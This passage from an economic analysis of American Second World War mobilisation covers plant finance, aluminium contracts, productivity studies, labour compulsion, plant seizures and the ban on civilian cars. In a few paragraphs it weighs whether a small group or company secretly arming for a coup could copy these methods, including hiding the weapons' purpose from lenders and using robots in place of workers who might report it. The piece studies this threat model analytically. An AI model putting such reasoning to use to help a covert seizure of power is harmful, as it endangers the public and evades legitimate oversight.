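The Army could do much more through the price it paid. If it paid $3,200 an engine towards the plant in the first year and nothing afterwards, the firm would earn exactly as much as under the lease, whether the war was short or long. The firm would still have to raise the $20 million first and trust the Army to place the orders. But this shows that a sufficiently generous customer could have given the firm everything the lease did.

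Leases also included an option to buy. The corporation's first lease, in September 1940, covered $8 million of machinery for the car maker Packard to build Rolls-Royce aircraft engines. The rent was $1,500 for each engine that Packard delivered to the American government. Packard could later buy the machinery for its cost plus 4 per cent a year in interest, minus either 10 per cent a year in depreciation or the rent already paid, whichever was less.

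For the invented plant after four years, with simple interest, these formulas give $15.2 million and $3.2 million, so the firm would have to pay $15.2 million to buy the plant. It would decline, because the plant is worth only $4 million. If peacetime demand had unexpectedly raised the plant's value to $18 million, the firm could buy it and gain $2.8 million. As a tenant, the firm could therefore profit from the plant after the war without risking a loss on it. For many firms, the rush into war work, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare to a gold rush, was much less risky than prospecting for gold.

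### What the public paid for

According to White, the government directly financed two thirds of the roughly $25 billion the country spent on industrial facilities during the war. He puts its share in 1917–19 at about a tenth of $6 billion, but warns that this figure is misleading because First World War contracts often included the cost of the contractor's new plant in the price of the goods.

The Defense Plant Corporation alone accounted for about a third of wartime plant. *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* (Henderson 1946), by the then chairman of the parent body, reports that the corporation had authorised $8.97 billion of projects by the end of 1945. Bossie and Mason put its actual spending at $7.8 billion. PBS's *Jones and Associates* counts 2,300 projects in 46 states and overseas. American Affairs credits the corporation with two thirds of new capacity,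 but this looks like the whole government's share. American Affairs values the corporation's plants at $9.2 billion, and even that would be only 37 per cent of White's total.

The table shows the largest sums that the Reconstruction Finance Corporation and its subsidiaries authorised for manufacturing plant. Nearly all of these authorisations went through the Defense Plant Corporation, except in aviation gasoline. The last column gives American Affairs' estimate of the share of national production that came from the Defense Plant Corporation's investments.

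| Industry | Authorised, $ billion | Share of US production |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, engines and parts | 3.25 | 71% |
| Aluminium and magnesium | 1.35 | 58% of aluminium, 90% of magnesium |
| Steel and pig iron | 1.26 | not given |
| Synthetic rubber | 1.06 | 96% |
| Aviation gasoline | 0.65 | not given |

Henderson writes that the lender and its subsidiaries financed practically all of the new facilities for aluminium and magnesium, and all of those for synthetic rubber and high-octane gasoline. Synthetic rubber had hardly existed as an industry before Japan captured 97 per cent of the American rubber supply. Bossie and Mason find that the public share was largest in the newest industries, and they attribute this to uncertainty about what would sell after the war. New industries also have less money of their own, so some of the pattern may reflect which firms could afford to build. The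 average aircraft firm dated from 1927, while the steel companies were old and large.

Most of this money came too late to explain why munitions growth accelerated sharply in January 1942. By the end of 1941 the lender and its subsidiaries had authorised $2.1 billion for plants. They authorised another $4.2 billion in the first half of 1942, but those plants could only contribute later. The staff tried to act on each request within a day. Auditors later complained of an "excessive disregard of cost" and could not establish how much the corporation had invested in each plant.

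### Alcoa and Reynolds

Moving quickly was much harder when only one company knew how to do the work. Alcoa had made all the raw aluminium produced in the United States since 1888. The Justice Department was prosecuting it as a monopoly, but the officials who planned production depended on it for technical and market information. Alcoa assured them that it already had enough capacity. In 1941 the officials calculated that the aircraft programme would leave the country short of at least 600 million pounds of aluminium, and they proposed to give half of the new capacity to other producers.

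Reynolds Metals, which had been making foil and other products from Alcoa's ingots, was willing to compete with Alcoa. White lists Reynolds among five companies that together received $265 million in government loans for facilities. Because a borrower owned the plant and owed the money, Reynolds took a risk that a Defense Plant Corporation tenant did not. In June 1941 the Defense Plant Corporation's staff also worked out an agreement with Reynolds for new aluminium capacity. Before it was signed, Jesse Jones, who controlled the corporation's parent lender, took over and spent a week negotiating with Alcoa's chairman instead. American Affairs reports that Jones began by asking the chairman how aluminium was made.

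Under Jones's proposed deal, Alcoa would build all 600 million pounds of capacity at public expense, and Reynolds would operate 100 million of it. Alcoa would keep 15 per cent of the profits from the government's plants and pay the rest as rent, while the government covered any losses. The deal also protected Alcoa's own plants by requiring the government's plants to make cuts twice as large as Alcoa's if demand fell below 75 per cent of Alcoa's capacity.

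Less than a tenth of the new capacity was ready by the attack on Pearl Harbor, which American Affairs blames largely on Jones's haggling. National aluminium capacity reached 1.84 billion pounds in 1943, nearly eight times its earlier level. The country got its aluminium by paying for it, but late and largely on the seller's terms. Bethlehem Steel also held out for better terms than other steel firms had accepted, and Durr resigned over that contract. He warned that in an emergency the government could not safely act as if it were "weaker than any of its corporations". A private buyer would have to deal with the same sellers without the Justice Department's support.

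### Whether larger orders raised productivity

Besides adding factories, guaranteed government orders may help plants learn to work better as they fill large orders. That learning would raise output beyond what the additional workers and machines would produce. This is difficult to test because officials preferred to buy from plants they expected to perform well. A productive plant would therefore have large orders even if it had learned nothing from filling them.

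*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) deals with this problem by using changes in military strategy. Its data are monthly reports on 204 production lines, each making one aircraft model at one plant. It predicts demand for each line from the number of aircraft of the same broad type, such as bombers or fighters, that all the other plants were making. In 1943, for example, commanders wanted more fighters because bombers needed escorts, not because of how well any particular fighter plant was doing.

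He finds that a line's productivity rose by about a third of a per cent within a year for each additional 1 per cent of demand. A plant with 10 per cent more orders therefore met roughly a third of the increase by working more productively and the rest with more labour and capital. The gain was 60 to 100 per cent larger in plants that had been short of capacity at the start of the war, as measured by the number of shifts they ran, the hours their employees worked and other indicators. Plants under pressure were more likely to replace custom building with production lines. They also sent more work to subcontractors and did more to keep their workers from staying away or quitting.

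This is good evidence that demand mattered, but it can't show how much the guarantees added. Every plant in the data sold to the same government, and most contracts were cost-plus-fixed-fee, so there is no comparison group of plants that had large orders but no protection against loss. Some production lines also benefited from command power, since heavy bombers had their own blanket priority rating.

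Lafond and colleagues ask how much of the fall in wartime costs came from experience. They write the cost of one unit as

c = c₀ · Z^(−b) · e^(−at)

where Z is the number of units made so far, t is time and c₀ is a constant. The parameter b measures how strongly experience lowers the cost, and a is the rate at which the cost would fall anyway. If b were 0.3, each doubling of cumulative production would cut the cost by about 19 per cent.

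In peacetime, production often grows at a fairly steady rate, so experience and time increase together and their effects are hard to separate. War orders rose rapidly and then fell. Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours needed to build each car kept falling. Lafond and colleagues attribute the decline in costs about equally to experience and to the passage of time, based on 152 series on labour productivity, early and late costs for 523 products, and ten indices of contract prices.

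Larger orders could therefore have sped up only about half of the improvement, since the rest came with time. This is an average across products that varied widely, and some hardly became cheaper with experience. It is also unclear whether experience itself lowered costs or whether something that grew alongside it did, such as research.

### Why productivity could fall at the same time

Field's result for manufacturing as a whole is much less favourable. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) estimates that total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, fell by 3.7 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944, a loss of about a tenth in three years. Field attributes the decline to the sudden change in what factories made, along with shortages, hoarding and interrupted production.

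*The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) explains how productivity can fail to rise while the cost of every weapon is falling. Suppose a plant makes B-24 bombers more cheaply each month, then retools for the larger B-29. The first B-29s are very expensive, but their cost then falls too. Costs are falling at almost any time, yet the plant may be no more productive at the end than at the beginning. Whether it is more productive depends on how many B-24s one B-29 is worth. B-29s cost about three times as much on average, but only the government bought them, so there is no market price from which to judge whether they were three times as good.

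For the same reason, Field puts more trust in his comparison of two peacetime years, which shows productivity falling by 1.4 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced and sees the war as a great boost to productivity. In *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018), Field accepts that the gains from learning in ships and aircraft were real, but argues that they did not spread to the rest of the economy.

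His result also seems to conflict with the nearly eightfold rise in output per worker in the munitions industry after 1940. But much of that rise probably came from moving workers from other products to weapons, not from workers becoming more productive. Munitions output in 1940 was $2.8 billion, or only about $640 for each of the 4.4 million people who worked in the industry that September, so most of them must have been making something else.

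Production can surge while productivity falls, as long as somebody pays for the extra labour and machines. Field calculates that government-owned capital rose from about 8 per cent of the private manufacturing stock in 1941 to 50 per cent in 1944. If he is right, the surge was more expensive than the falling cost of each weapon suggests, and a buyer with a fixed budget could have afforded less of it.

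### Whether paying is a command power

Most of these instruments were purchasing power by the definition used here, since Curtiss-Wright could refuse a government loan, and Alcoa and Bethlehem could hold out for better terms. Any sufficiently rich company can build a factory and lease it to an operator, pay a supplier in advance or guarantee a supplier's bank loan. The tax write-off is an exception, because only a government can offer it. Renegotiation is another, because a private customer can't reopen a price without the seller's agreement.

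In hindsight, the guarantees look very cheap, largely because the government was also the final customer for most war production. The V loans made a profit, and Henderson puts the government's net investment in pooled machine tools at less than $3 million. The tools sold because the government was ordering tens of billions of dollars' worth of weapons, and contractors used its payments to repay their banks.

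A private group could create demand in the same way, but if its project failed, its guarantees would all come due at once, when it was least able to pay. Suppliers would know this and might insist on cash. A government can still pay after a failure by taxing, borrowing or creating money. John Snyder, who helped run the Defense Plant Corporation, recalled that it had "carte blanche in drawing on the Treasury". The corporation could also build plants before Congress had voted all the money. In about 70 per cent of cases, the agency that requested a plant paid part of the cost at once and promised the rest if Congress provided it. At the end of 1945, those agencies still owed about $2 billion.

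Munitions cost far more than the factories that made them. The government paid two thirds of the $25 billion spent on plant over the whole war, or about $17 billion, while munitions output in 1944 alone was worth $61.3 billion. A group that wanted to copy the arrangement would have to pay for the munitions as well as the factories, and it could not raise the money through taxes.

The year 1941 is the closest thing to a test of finance with few other powers. Munitions output tripled, and Field says almost all the wartime controls came after Japan attacked in December. He somewhat overstates this, because priority ratings were already in use and officials were allocating copper. Output started from a very low level, but it grew faster in 1941, when the country was still at peace and most of its civilian factories were running, than in 1943 under the Controlled Materials Plan.

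A small group might not need a guarantee against losing wartime demand. The wartime firms feared being left with plants that had no other use, whereas the company in Forethought's scenario can run its factories at a profit until it converts them. Ordinary investors might finance such factories because they expect to make money. Equipment that could only make weapons would be harder to finance, because the company would have to pay for it without military orders and hide its purpose from lenders.

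## Conscripted and directed labour

A company that leased its factory from the government still had to find workers, which became much harder as the war went on. About 9 million Americans were unemployed in July 1940, but only 780,000 were by September 1943, close to the practical minimum. A plant could still attract workers by raising pay, but many would now come from other war plants. The other main belligerents also ran short of workers, and their governments differed greatly in how far they would go to make people work where the state wanted them.

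### From higher wages to forced labour

Labour direction is the legal power to send workers to a job or forbid them to leave it. It lies between the mildest measure, offering more pay, and the harshest, holding people captive and making them work. Any employer can offer more pay, and any worker can turn it down.

| Measure | What a worker risks by refusing | Wartime example |
|---|---|---|
| Higher wages | Missing the extra pay | Incentive pay in American war plants |
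| Draft deferment | Conscription into the armed forces | American men of military age in essential jobs |
| Limits on quitting | Trouble finding other work, a fine or prison | Britain's Essential Work Order |
| Direction to a job | A fine or prison | British orders to move to a war factory |
| Forced labour | Violence, hunger or death | Foreign workers and prisoners in Germany |

Under deferment, the government promises not to draft a man while he has a factory job, but it doesn't order him to take one. This promise depends on the power to draft him, so a rich employer can't make it.

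Britain directed workers to jobs and restricted their right to quit. In May 1940 Parliament gave the government power over all persons and property, which allowed Ernest Bevin, the Minister of Labour, to direct anyone to any job. The Essential Work Order of March 1941 forbade workers in listed firms to leave without an official's permission. Their employers could not dismiss them freely and had to guarantee them a weekly wage. Women began to register for work that spring. In December Parliament made unmarried women between 20 and 30 liable to conscription. They could choose the women's services, civil defence or industry.

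*Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) reports that women who had not worked outside the home before made up 80 per cent of the growth in Britain's labour force between 1939 and 1943. About 2.5 million women joined the labour force during the war. Some would have joined without conscription, for the pay or to help win the war, so 2.5 million is an upper limit on the number conscription added.

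A Soviet decree of June 1940 made quitting a job a crime punishable by two to four months in prison. From December 1941 the state treated workers who left war industries as deserters, who faced sentences of five to eight years, and in February 1942 it gave itself the power to mobilise city dwellers without jobs. Women's share of the Soviet labour force rose from 38 per cent in 1940 to 53 per cent in 1942. Gropman adds that the Soviet Union put some 4.5 million prisoners to work.

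Germany could conscript its own citizens for work from 1938, but during the war it depended more and more on foreigners. Hitler put Fritz Sauckel in charge of labour in March 1942, and Sauckel brought in millions of people from the occupied countries, many of them seized by his agents in round-ups. Gropman puts the number of slave labourers and prisoners of war at 7.5 million, which by 1944 was about a quarter of the German workforce. Some western Europeans had signed contracts, but concentration camp inmates worked under guard, and many of them died.

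### The country without a labour draft

The United States produced more weapons than any of these countries but never adopted general conscription of civilian workers, so it is the hard case for the premise that wartime surges depended on command powers.

The War Manpower Commission, created in April 1942, was the agency in charge. The National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* lists its functions as recruiting and training labour, studying how employers used it, and collecting information about the labour market. The Commission did limit quitting somewhat. Under its local plans, a worker who left an essential job usually needed a release before another employer could hire him. It also set ceilings on how many people a plant could employ, so that workers would go to more urgent plants.

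The Commission had no statutory authority to enforce these ceilings, so when the government decided in December 1944 to extend them from war plants to industry in general, it had to use its power over materials. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) explains that a firm that ignored its ceiling could now lose its priority ratings and allocations. Before that could happen, the Commission had to certify that the firm had refused to comply, and the Board had to hold a hearing on whether scarce materials had been wasted as a result. Workers who stayed at a firm that was over its ceiling broke no law.

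The government went further on the West Coast, where a shortage of workers was slowly forcing it to lower its goals for aircraft production. In September 1943 James Byrnes, who ran the home front for Roosevelt, extended a scheme from Buffalo, New York, to Seattle, Portland, San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego. In each area one committee rated the urgency of each plant's products, and another steered workers to the most urgent production. Time's *Manpower* reported that management and labour in Buffalo both disliked the scheme in principle, but that few denied it had worked. Byrnes also let the western committees cancel less essential contracts, which Buffalo's could not do, so that the people working on them would need new jobs and might take one in an aircraft plant.

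The War Production Board had 123 urgency committees by the end of 1944. That year they reviewed more than $7.7 billion of supply contracts and recommended approval for all but $29 million, less than 0.4 per cent of the total. Firms may have avoided proposing contracts they expected the committees to reject, so the low figure doesn't prove that the committees had little influence. Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite the historian George Flynn's view that the West Coast Plan made recruitment easier at key plants.

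Boeing's search for 9,000 workers in Seattle shows how much persuasion could do, although the government helped. The company sent scouts to the Middle West, local people went door to door asking housewives to take jobs, and a rally took place in the University of Washington's stadium. After three months, Time reported, Boeing was turning away applicants it could not absorb, even though 5,000 to 6,000 jobs were still open. But the War Manpower Commission had asked the local shipyards to lay off some 14,000 men. Recruiting drives elsewhere achieved very little by the autumn of 1943, because almost everyone willing to work already had a job.

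Officials could also send work to places that had workers. From September 1943 the War Production Board told the procurement agencies to avoid placing contracts where labour was short, unless they had no practical alternative. The Board preferred this to moving workers, partly because women whose jobs ended often left the labour market. A private buyer with a choice of locations can do the same without legal power.

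The Army and Navy still wanted a law that would let the state assign civilians to jobs. Time reported that the May-Bailey bill of 1945 would have let local draft boards move men aged 18 to 45 into essential industries and keep them there, including men the forces had rejected as unfit. The House approved it. In the Senate, the Military Affairs Committee heard protests from the National Association of Manufacturers, the Chamber of Commerce and both main union federations. According to Time, the committee then replaced the bill with a substitute from Senator Harley Kilgore, which would have left the problem to the War Manpower Commission. Time called the Senate's alternative toothless, and Congress enacted neither version.

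By then the American surge was already over. Munitions employment had peaked at 10.3 million in December 1943 and fell by more than a million over the next year, while annual output rose slightly. Conscripting workers might still have eased particular shortages. In 1944, programmes that were late or about to be late for lack of workers needed 150,000 to 250,000 more people at any time. That was less than 3 per cent of the munitions workforce, but many of the unfilled jobs were in foundries, and a shortage of castings for cylinder blocks and heads held back engine production all year.

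### Pressure from the draft and from wage controls

Even without a labour draft, a young man whose job in an aircraft plant kept him out of the army had a strong reason to stay there, whatever the pay. It is hard to say how many men stayed in war plants for this reason, since many were also earning more than before.

The draft can't directly account for the wartime rise in women's employment, because women were not subject to it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1944) found that women made up 40 per cent of the workforce in airframe plants in August 1944, compared with about 5 per cent in January 1942. Nationally, the number of women in the labour force grew by about 5 million between 1940 and 1944. The draft may have drawn women into work indirectly, because it left jobs vacant and many wives had to manage on a soldier's pay.

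The draft also took workers away from war production. The armed forces averaged 11.38 million people in 1944, and radio and radar firms lost key employees to the draft because so many of their skilled workers were young. The Army sometimes had to send men back, releasing 2,800 copper miners in 1942 and some 1,100 foundry workers at the end of 1944. These soldiers probably came closer than any other Americans to working under direction, since a man who left the foundry would presumably have had to return to his unit. At about the same time, however, Byrnes required essential industries to make 30 per cent of their men available for the draft. Gropman doubts that Byrnes had the legal authority to do this, but the industries complied despite industrialists' protests. A small group that wanted weapons but no mass army would not lose workers in this way.

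Wage controls worked differently, by limiting what employers could offer. The National War Labor Board set wages, so a foundry losing workers to a shipyard could not simply raise its pay. Foundry work was hot and dirty, and unskilled workers started at only about 65 cents an hour. In 1944 the Board approved more than 1,000 wage increases for foundries and forges. Together with longer hours, these raised average weekly earnings in foundries by 10 to 25 per cent over two years. Foundries stopped losing workers, and their output of castings rose by 20 per cent, mostly because each worker produced more.

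Wage controls had therefore caused some of the government's labour shortages, just as price controls had caused some of its steel shortages. Higher pay could get more work done even when almost nobody was unemployed. The War Production Board reports that new incentive schemes covered about a million workers in 1944, and that output per hour rose by an average of about 40 per cent in the first 90 days, while wages rose by 15 to 20 per cent. The plants that adopted the schemes may have been the ones with the most room to improve, so other plants might have gained less.

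American workers also went on strike far more than a government with full control of labour would have allowed. According to Gropman, the country lost 13.5 million working days to strikes in 1943, even though the government seized some plants to end them. That is about a quarter of a day for each of the roughly 55 million civilian workers. The strikes could hold up individual plants, but they can't have reduced total output by much.

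### How much unemployed workers contributed

Americans needed less compulsion partly because many were looking for work when mobilisation began. Five million were still unemployed at the end of 1941. Germany had put its unemployed to work before the war, and women already made up 37.4 per cent of its civilian labour force, compared with 25.8 per cent in the United States.

Between the summer of 1940 and 1943, unemployment fell by about 8.2 million and the number of women in the labour force rose by 4.9 million, adding 13.1 million people to those in work or in uniform. Over about the same period, the armed forces grew by roughly 8.5 million and the munitions industry by 5.8 million, a total of 14.3 million. By this rough calculation, unemployed people and women new to the labour force could have supplied about nine tenths of the growth in net terms. Many of the moves were indirect. For example,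 a shop assistant might join the Army and be replaced in the shop by someone who had been unemployed.

The regression that Landon-Lane and Rockoff used to test the Controlled Materials Plan also measures this link. If g is the percentage growth of munitions output in a month and U is the number of unemployed, in thousands, a month earlier, their estimate for months without the plan is

g = −55.39 + 8.33 · ln U

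The equation predicts that munitions output will grow by almost 14 per cent in a month with 4 million unemployed, about 8 per cent with 2 million, and about 2 per cent with 1 million. The t-statistic on unemployment is 3.45, so the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance.

The link with unemployment is strongest for guns, ammunition, communication equipment and other supplies. Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe unemployment as significant for every type of munitions, but the t-statistics are only 1.81 for aircraft and 1.05 for vehicles, below the usual threshold of about 2. The weak result for aircraft makes sense if the plants were hiring many women who had been at home and were not counted as unemployed.

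The unemployment figures make it plausible that the supply of workers determined how fast munitions output grew, but this regression adds only modest support. Unemployment was falling for most of the period, while percentage growth was also slowing for other reasons. Output had started from a low base, new plants were finishing their initial expansion, and the government was beginning to have enough of some weapons. Almost anything that declined steadily through 1942 and 1943 would therefore have appeared to explain the slowdown.

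The American case shows that a country with millions of people looking for work can raise arms production very quickly without labour conscription. It is weaker evidence about a country that starts with full employment, because by the time the United States reached full employment, it only needed to keep output near its peak, and rising productivity let it do so with fewer workers.

### Output and compulsion compared

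Gropman reproduces the economic historian Mark Harrison's estimates of each country's output of combat munitions, a narrower category than the War Production Board's munitions total. The table gives output in billions of dollars at 1944 American prices. The war's share of national product is for 1943 and includes resources from abroad. The last column compares output per hour in munitions industries in 1944.

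| | Main compulsion of civilian workers | Output, 1940 | Output, 1944 | Multiple | War share, % | Output per hour (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Loose limits on quitting and hiring | 1.5 | 42 | 28 | 47 | 100 |
| Britain | Direction and conscription of women | 3.5 | 11 | 3.1 | 57 | 41 |
| Soviet Union | Prison for leaving war work; prison labour | 5 | 16 | 3.2 | 76 | 39 |
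| Germany | Forced labour on a vast scale | 6 | 17 | 2.8 | 76 | 48 |

The appearance that compulsion was useless comes largely from measuring growth from 1940. The United States used the least compulsion and had by far the largest increase from that year, but it had hardly begun war production in 1940, when Britain and Germany were already at war. Between 1942 and 1944, American output grew by a factor of 2.1 and German output by a factor of 2.0. Germany was bringing in huge numbers of forced labourers during those years, although it was also reorganising its war industries.

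Freedom does not explain the high productivity of American workers, because American factories were far more productive long before anyone had to choose a wartime labour policy. Before the war, Britain and the Soviet Union produced 36 per cent as much per hour as the United States in manufacturing as a whole, and Germany 41 per cent. These figures, which Gropman takes from the historian Paul Koistinen, are close to the wartime ones.

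Compulsion would be more likely to affect the number of hours people worked on weapons. Dividing each country's 1944 output by its output per hour gives a rough estimate of those hours. If the American total is 100, the Soviet total is 98, the German 84 and the British 64. But Germany had only about 60 per cent of the American population, and Britain had about 60 per cent of Germany's. Per inhabitant, Germany therefore put about 40 per cent more hours into combat munitions than the United States, and Britain about 75 per cent more. Counting the forced labourers as part of Germany's population reduces its lead to a little under 30 per cent. The calculation combines two sets of estimates that may define munitions differently, so it is useful only for large differences.

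One would expect these differences if compulsion got people to work more hours on weapons without making those hours more productive, but they would look much the same if compulsion had achieved nothing. Britain was under air attack and Germany and the Soviet Union were fighting for survival, so their people had more reason to accept war work. They were also poorer than Americans and had to give up more civilian production to get the same number of weapons. In Britain and the Soviet Union, only about 30 per cent of women aged 14 and over were at home, compared with about twice that share in the United States, where the government did not need to bring more of them into work.

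Governments also turned to compulsion because they were short of workers, so a country's use of it partly reflects how difficult its situation was. Four countries are too few to separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the shortage. The Soviet Union had also lost 40 per cent of its most productive territory, while American factories were beyond the reach of bombers. Britain and the Soviet Union also relied on goods produced by workers abroad. Net imports amounted to 10 per cent of national income in Britain in 1943 and 18 per cent in the Soviet Union, much of it American aid.

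The harsher forms of compulsion would be of little use to a small group before a coup. To hold people captive and make them work, it would already need guards and a place that the police could not enter. It could offer high wages instead, and in a free labour market it could pay more than an American foundry was allowed to in 1943. But the wartime government also had voluntary help from the public, because most Americans wanted it to win. People in Seattle knocked on their neighbours' doors to find workers for Boeing. A company arming for a coup could not ask for that kind of help, and unless robots did the work, any employee who discovered what the weapons were for might go to the authorities.

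## Requisition, plant seizure and bans on civilian production

Wartime governments could also compel the owners of factories and materials, using four powers that worked in different ways. One was requisition, the compulsory taking of property or its use, though people often use the word for all four.

In a plant seizure, the state temporarily takes control of a working business, usually keeps its staff, and then gives it back. A compulsory order leaves the owner in charge but requires the firm to make something for the government. A limitation order bans or restricts a product and leaves the firm to decide what to make instead.

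| Power | What the owner loses | American legal basis | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requisition | Property or its use, for compensation | Acts of October 1941 (goods and machinery) and March 1942 (land and buildings) | A warehouse in Chicago, 1942 |
| Plant seizure | Control of a working business, for a time | Draft law of 1940, War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, or the president's own claimed authority | Montgomery Ward, 1944 |
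| Compulsory order | The right to turn down a customer | Draft law of 1940 and the laws on priorities | Valves and motors, 1943 |
| Limitation order | The right to make a product | The laws on priorities | Passenger cars, 1942 |

In the Chicago case, the government took part of a building where General Motors stored car parts, and the company had to clear out its storage bins. They went to court over how much the government owed. Justice William Douglas later cited the case in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), a Supreme Court dispute over seized steel mills, to show that the government must pay even for temporary possession.

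Compulsory orders were the mildest of the four, since a firm that obeyed kept its plant and got paid. An everyday example is General Scheduling Order M-293, which obliged component makers to accept the War Production Board's orders at their regular prices. The draft law of 1940 was harsher, as it let the president place an obligatory order with a firm for goods it was able to make, and seize the plant if the firm refused. Congress kept this power in the draft law of 1948. Justice Tom Clark explained in the steel case that the 1948 power covered a producer that "refuses or fails" to fill the order in time.

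### What the seizures were for

The first American seizure of the period came in June 1941, six months before the country entered the war. Workers at North American Aviation's plant in Inglewood, California, which made bombers and training aircraft, went on strike for higher pay while a federal board was still mediating. On June 9 Roosevelt ordered the Army to take over the plant, and about 2,500 soldiers cleared away the pickets. The strike collapsed within days. The Army gave the plant back in early July, and the workers got much of the raise they had wanted.

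The owners of North American hardly objected, because the Army had ended a strike they couldn't end themselves. At Montgomery Ward, a mail-order company in Chicago, the government acted against the management. The ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952* recounts that the company had ignored a National War Labor Board order to recognise a union whose 12,000 members were on strike. On April 26, 1944, 30 soldiers with rifles marched into its headquarters. The chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to leave, and two soldiers carried him out the next day.

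Montgomery Ward sold clothes, farm supplies and household goods, so the seizure did very little for munitions output. The government wanted to protect the authority of the Labor Board, which it relied on to settle disputes throughout the war industries. Its legal case was stronger than in 1941, because the War Labor Disputes Act of June 1943 had given the president specific power to seize businesses in labour disputes. A federal appeals court later upheld the seizure under that act.

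In his opinion in the steel case, Justice Felix Frankfurter counted twelve seizures that Roosevelt had made before the 1943 act and sorted them by legal basis. Existing statutes supported three, and six others came after Congress declared war in December 1941. The remaining three, made between June and December 1941, had neither a declaration of war nor, in Frankfurter's view, a statute behind them. These were the seizures of North American, a shipyard in New Jersey and an aircraft-parts firm called Air Associates. All three arose from labour disputes, and at the shipyard and Air Associates it was management that had rejected the mediators' proposals.

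Dozens more seizures followed during the rest of the war, again mostly over labour. They came too late to explain the production surge, most of which had happened by mid-1943.

A few seizures did aim to improve production directly. In April 1942 the Navy took over Brewster Aeronautical, which was far behind on its aircraft orders, and installed new managers. Brewster continued to perform badly, and the Navy cancelled its contract in 1944. Even if the new managers had succeeded, they would only have got more out of existing factories, because seizing a plant does not create a new one.

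A seizure can save production that a strike would have stopped, but the average worker lost only about a quarter of a day to strikes in 1943. If seizures had prevented ten times that loss, they would have saved about one per cent of working time. The benefit may have been larger where a plant made a scarce component, but it can't have accounted for much of a twenty-two-fold rise.

### The end of civilian cars

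Limitation orders affected far more production than seizures did, and cars are the most important case. *Arsenal in Transition*, by an Army strategist, traces the car industry's conversion to military production (Wanek, 2026). Americans bought 3.7 million cars in 1940, and the industry employed 516,000 people. It used more steel, rubber, plate glass, nickel and lead than any other civilian industry. No car manufacturer had made military equipment before 1939, and in 1940 only 8 per cent of the industry's workforce was doing defence work.

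The manufacturers had good reasons to keep making cars. After a decade of depression, annual sales had risen from 2 million in 1938 to 3.8 million in 1941. Government finance could remove much of the risk of tooling up for military work, but it did not replace the profits a company would lose by making fewer cars in the best market for years.

The government first tried to negotiate. In April 1941 William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who now ran the Office of Production Management, asked carmakers to cut production by 20 per cent for six months from August. They agreed, partly because he measured the cut from a year of record output, so they would lose few sales. The three largest companies accepted a cut of 21.5 per cent and medium-sized ones a cut of 15 per cent, while small ones were exempt.

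A rival agency responsible for prices and civilian supply thought this far too little and announced a compulsory 50 per cent cut without consulting Knudsen's staff. After a long argument, Knudsen announced a compulsory cut of 43 per cent for the year starting in August 1941. His staff had been reluctant to cut so much because they expected car workers to lose their jobs before defence contracts could provide new ones.

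The War Production Board decided at its first meeting, in January 1942, that manufacturers could fill their quotas for that month but then had to stop making passenger cars. The last cars left the assembly lines in early February. The industry's defence work grew by 46 per cent in the next two months, and by July it made up an estimated 95.1 per cent of the industry's work. By the end of the year the government had issued about 60 limitation orders, covering nearly 1,000 consumer products.

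According to the Department of War's *During WWII, Industries Transitioned From Peacetime to Wartime Production*, factories made only 139 more cars in the entire war. That figure can't include the cars finished in January 1942. Industry statistics give about 223,000 cars for 1942, 139 for 1943 and 610 for 1944.

The car industry made trucks, tanks, guns, ammunition, aircraft engines and propellers instead. It later valued its war production at about $29 billion, very roughly a sixth of all American munitions. Not all of this came from converted car plants. Wanek explains that existing factories could make most of the trucks and jeeps, while tanks and aircraft needed both old plants and new ones built with public money.

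### What the ban did that money could not easily do

The ban left car manufacturers with workers, managers and factories they could not use to make cars, and the military was the one customer that badly wanted that capacity. Manufacturers could still negotiate over price, but their plants would sit idle if they refused military contracts.

Banning civilian production also solved a problem between the firms. Suppose the government wants three manufacturers to switch from cars, which earn each of them $100 million a year, to tanks, which could earn each $80 million. If two switch, the third has the car market almost to itself and might earn $200 million, so it will want more than that to switch. Since any of the three could be the last, each has a reason to ask for that much, and the government might have to pay $600 million in total. If it bans cars, all three should accept $80 million, or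 $240 million in total. These figures are invented, but real manufacturers also had reason to worry about losing customers to a rival while they were making tanks.

The timing of the surge makes it harder to say how much the ban added. Munitions output tripled in 1941, when the industry was having one of its best years for cars. The trend in monthly output then turned sharply upward in January 1942, before the ban had taken effect. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested for further acceleration that spring and summer, when the car plants were converting, and found none. The ban therefore can't have started the rapid growth, but it may well have helped sustain it. Output kept rising at the new pace for nearly two years, which required far more factory space and labour than the munitions makers had in January.

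Car production would have fallen even without a ban, because Japan's conquests had cut off most of the country's rubber and new cars would soon have had no tyres. Officials could also have stopped production by withholding steel from manufacturers. But a company that expected to get some steel eventually might have kept its production lines and workers ready for cars. The ban set a date after which it had no reason to do so.

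Wanek argues that the government's lack of authority before Pearl Harbor was a major cause of delay, and that stronger controls largely solved the problem. The car industry's behaviour in 1941 supports the first claim, since manufacturers volunteered only for a production cut that cost them little. It is less clear that the controls were largely responsible for what followed, because orders grew, new plants opened and the United States entered the war at about the same time.

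Firms whose factories were freed from civilian work still had to learn how to make weapons, and the government had found a useful way to teach them without compulsion. From 1938 it placed "educational orders", small contracts that paid firms to study a weapon, suggest changes that would make it easier to mass-produce, and test their methods. Winchester estimated that one such order let it begin full production of the M1 rifle a year earlier. Any customer with enough money can buy this kind of preparation if it is willing to let the supplier know what the product is.

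Even under the ban, the government relied on profit to get manufacturers to do the work well. Gropman quotes Secretary of War Henry Stimson's view that in a capitalist country "you've got to let business make money out of the process". The government compelled manufacturers by banning the civilian production they preferred, but its contracts with them were otherwise much like those of any large buyer.

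### The Soviet evacuation of 1941

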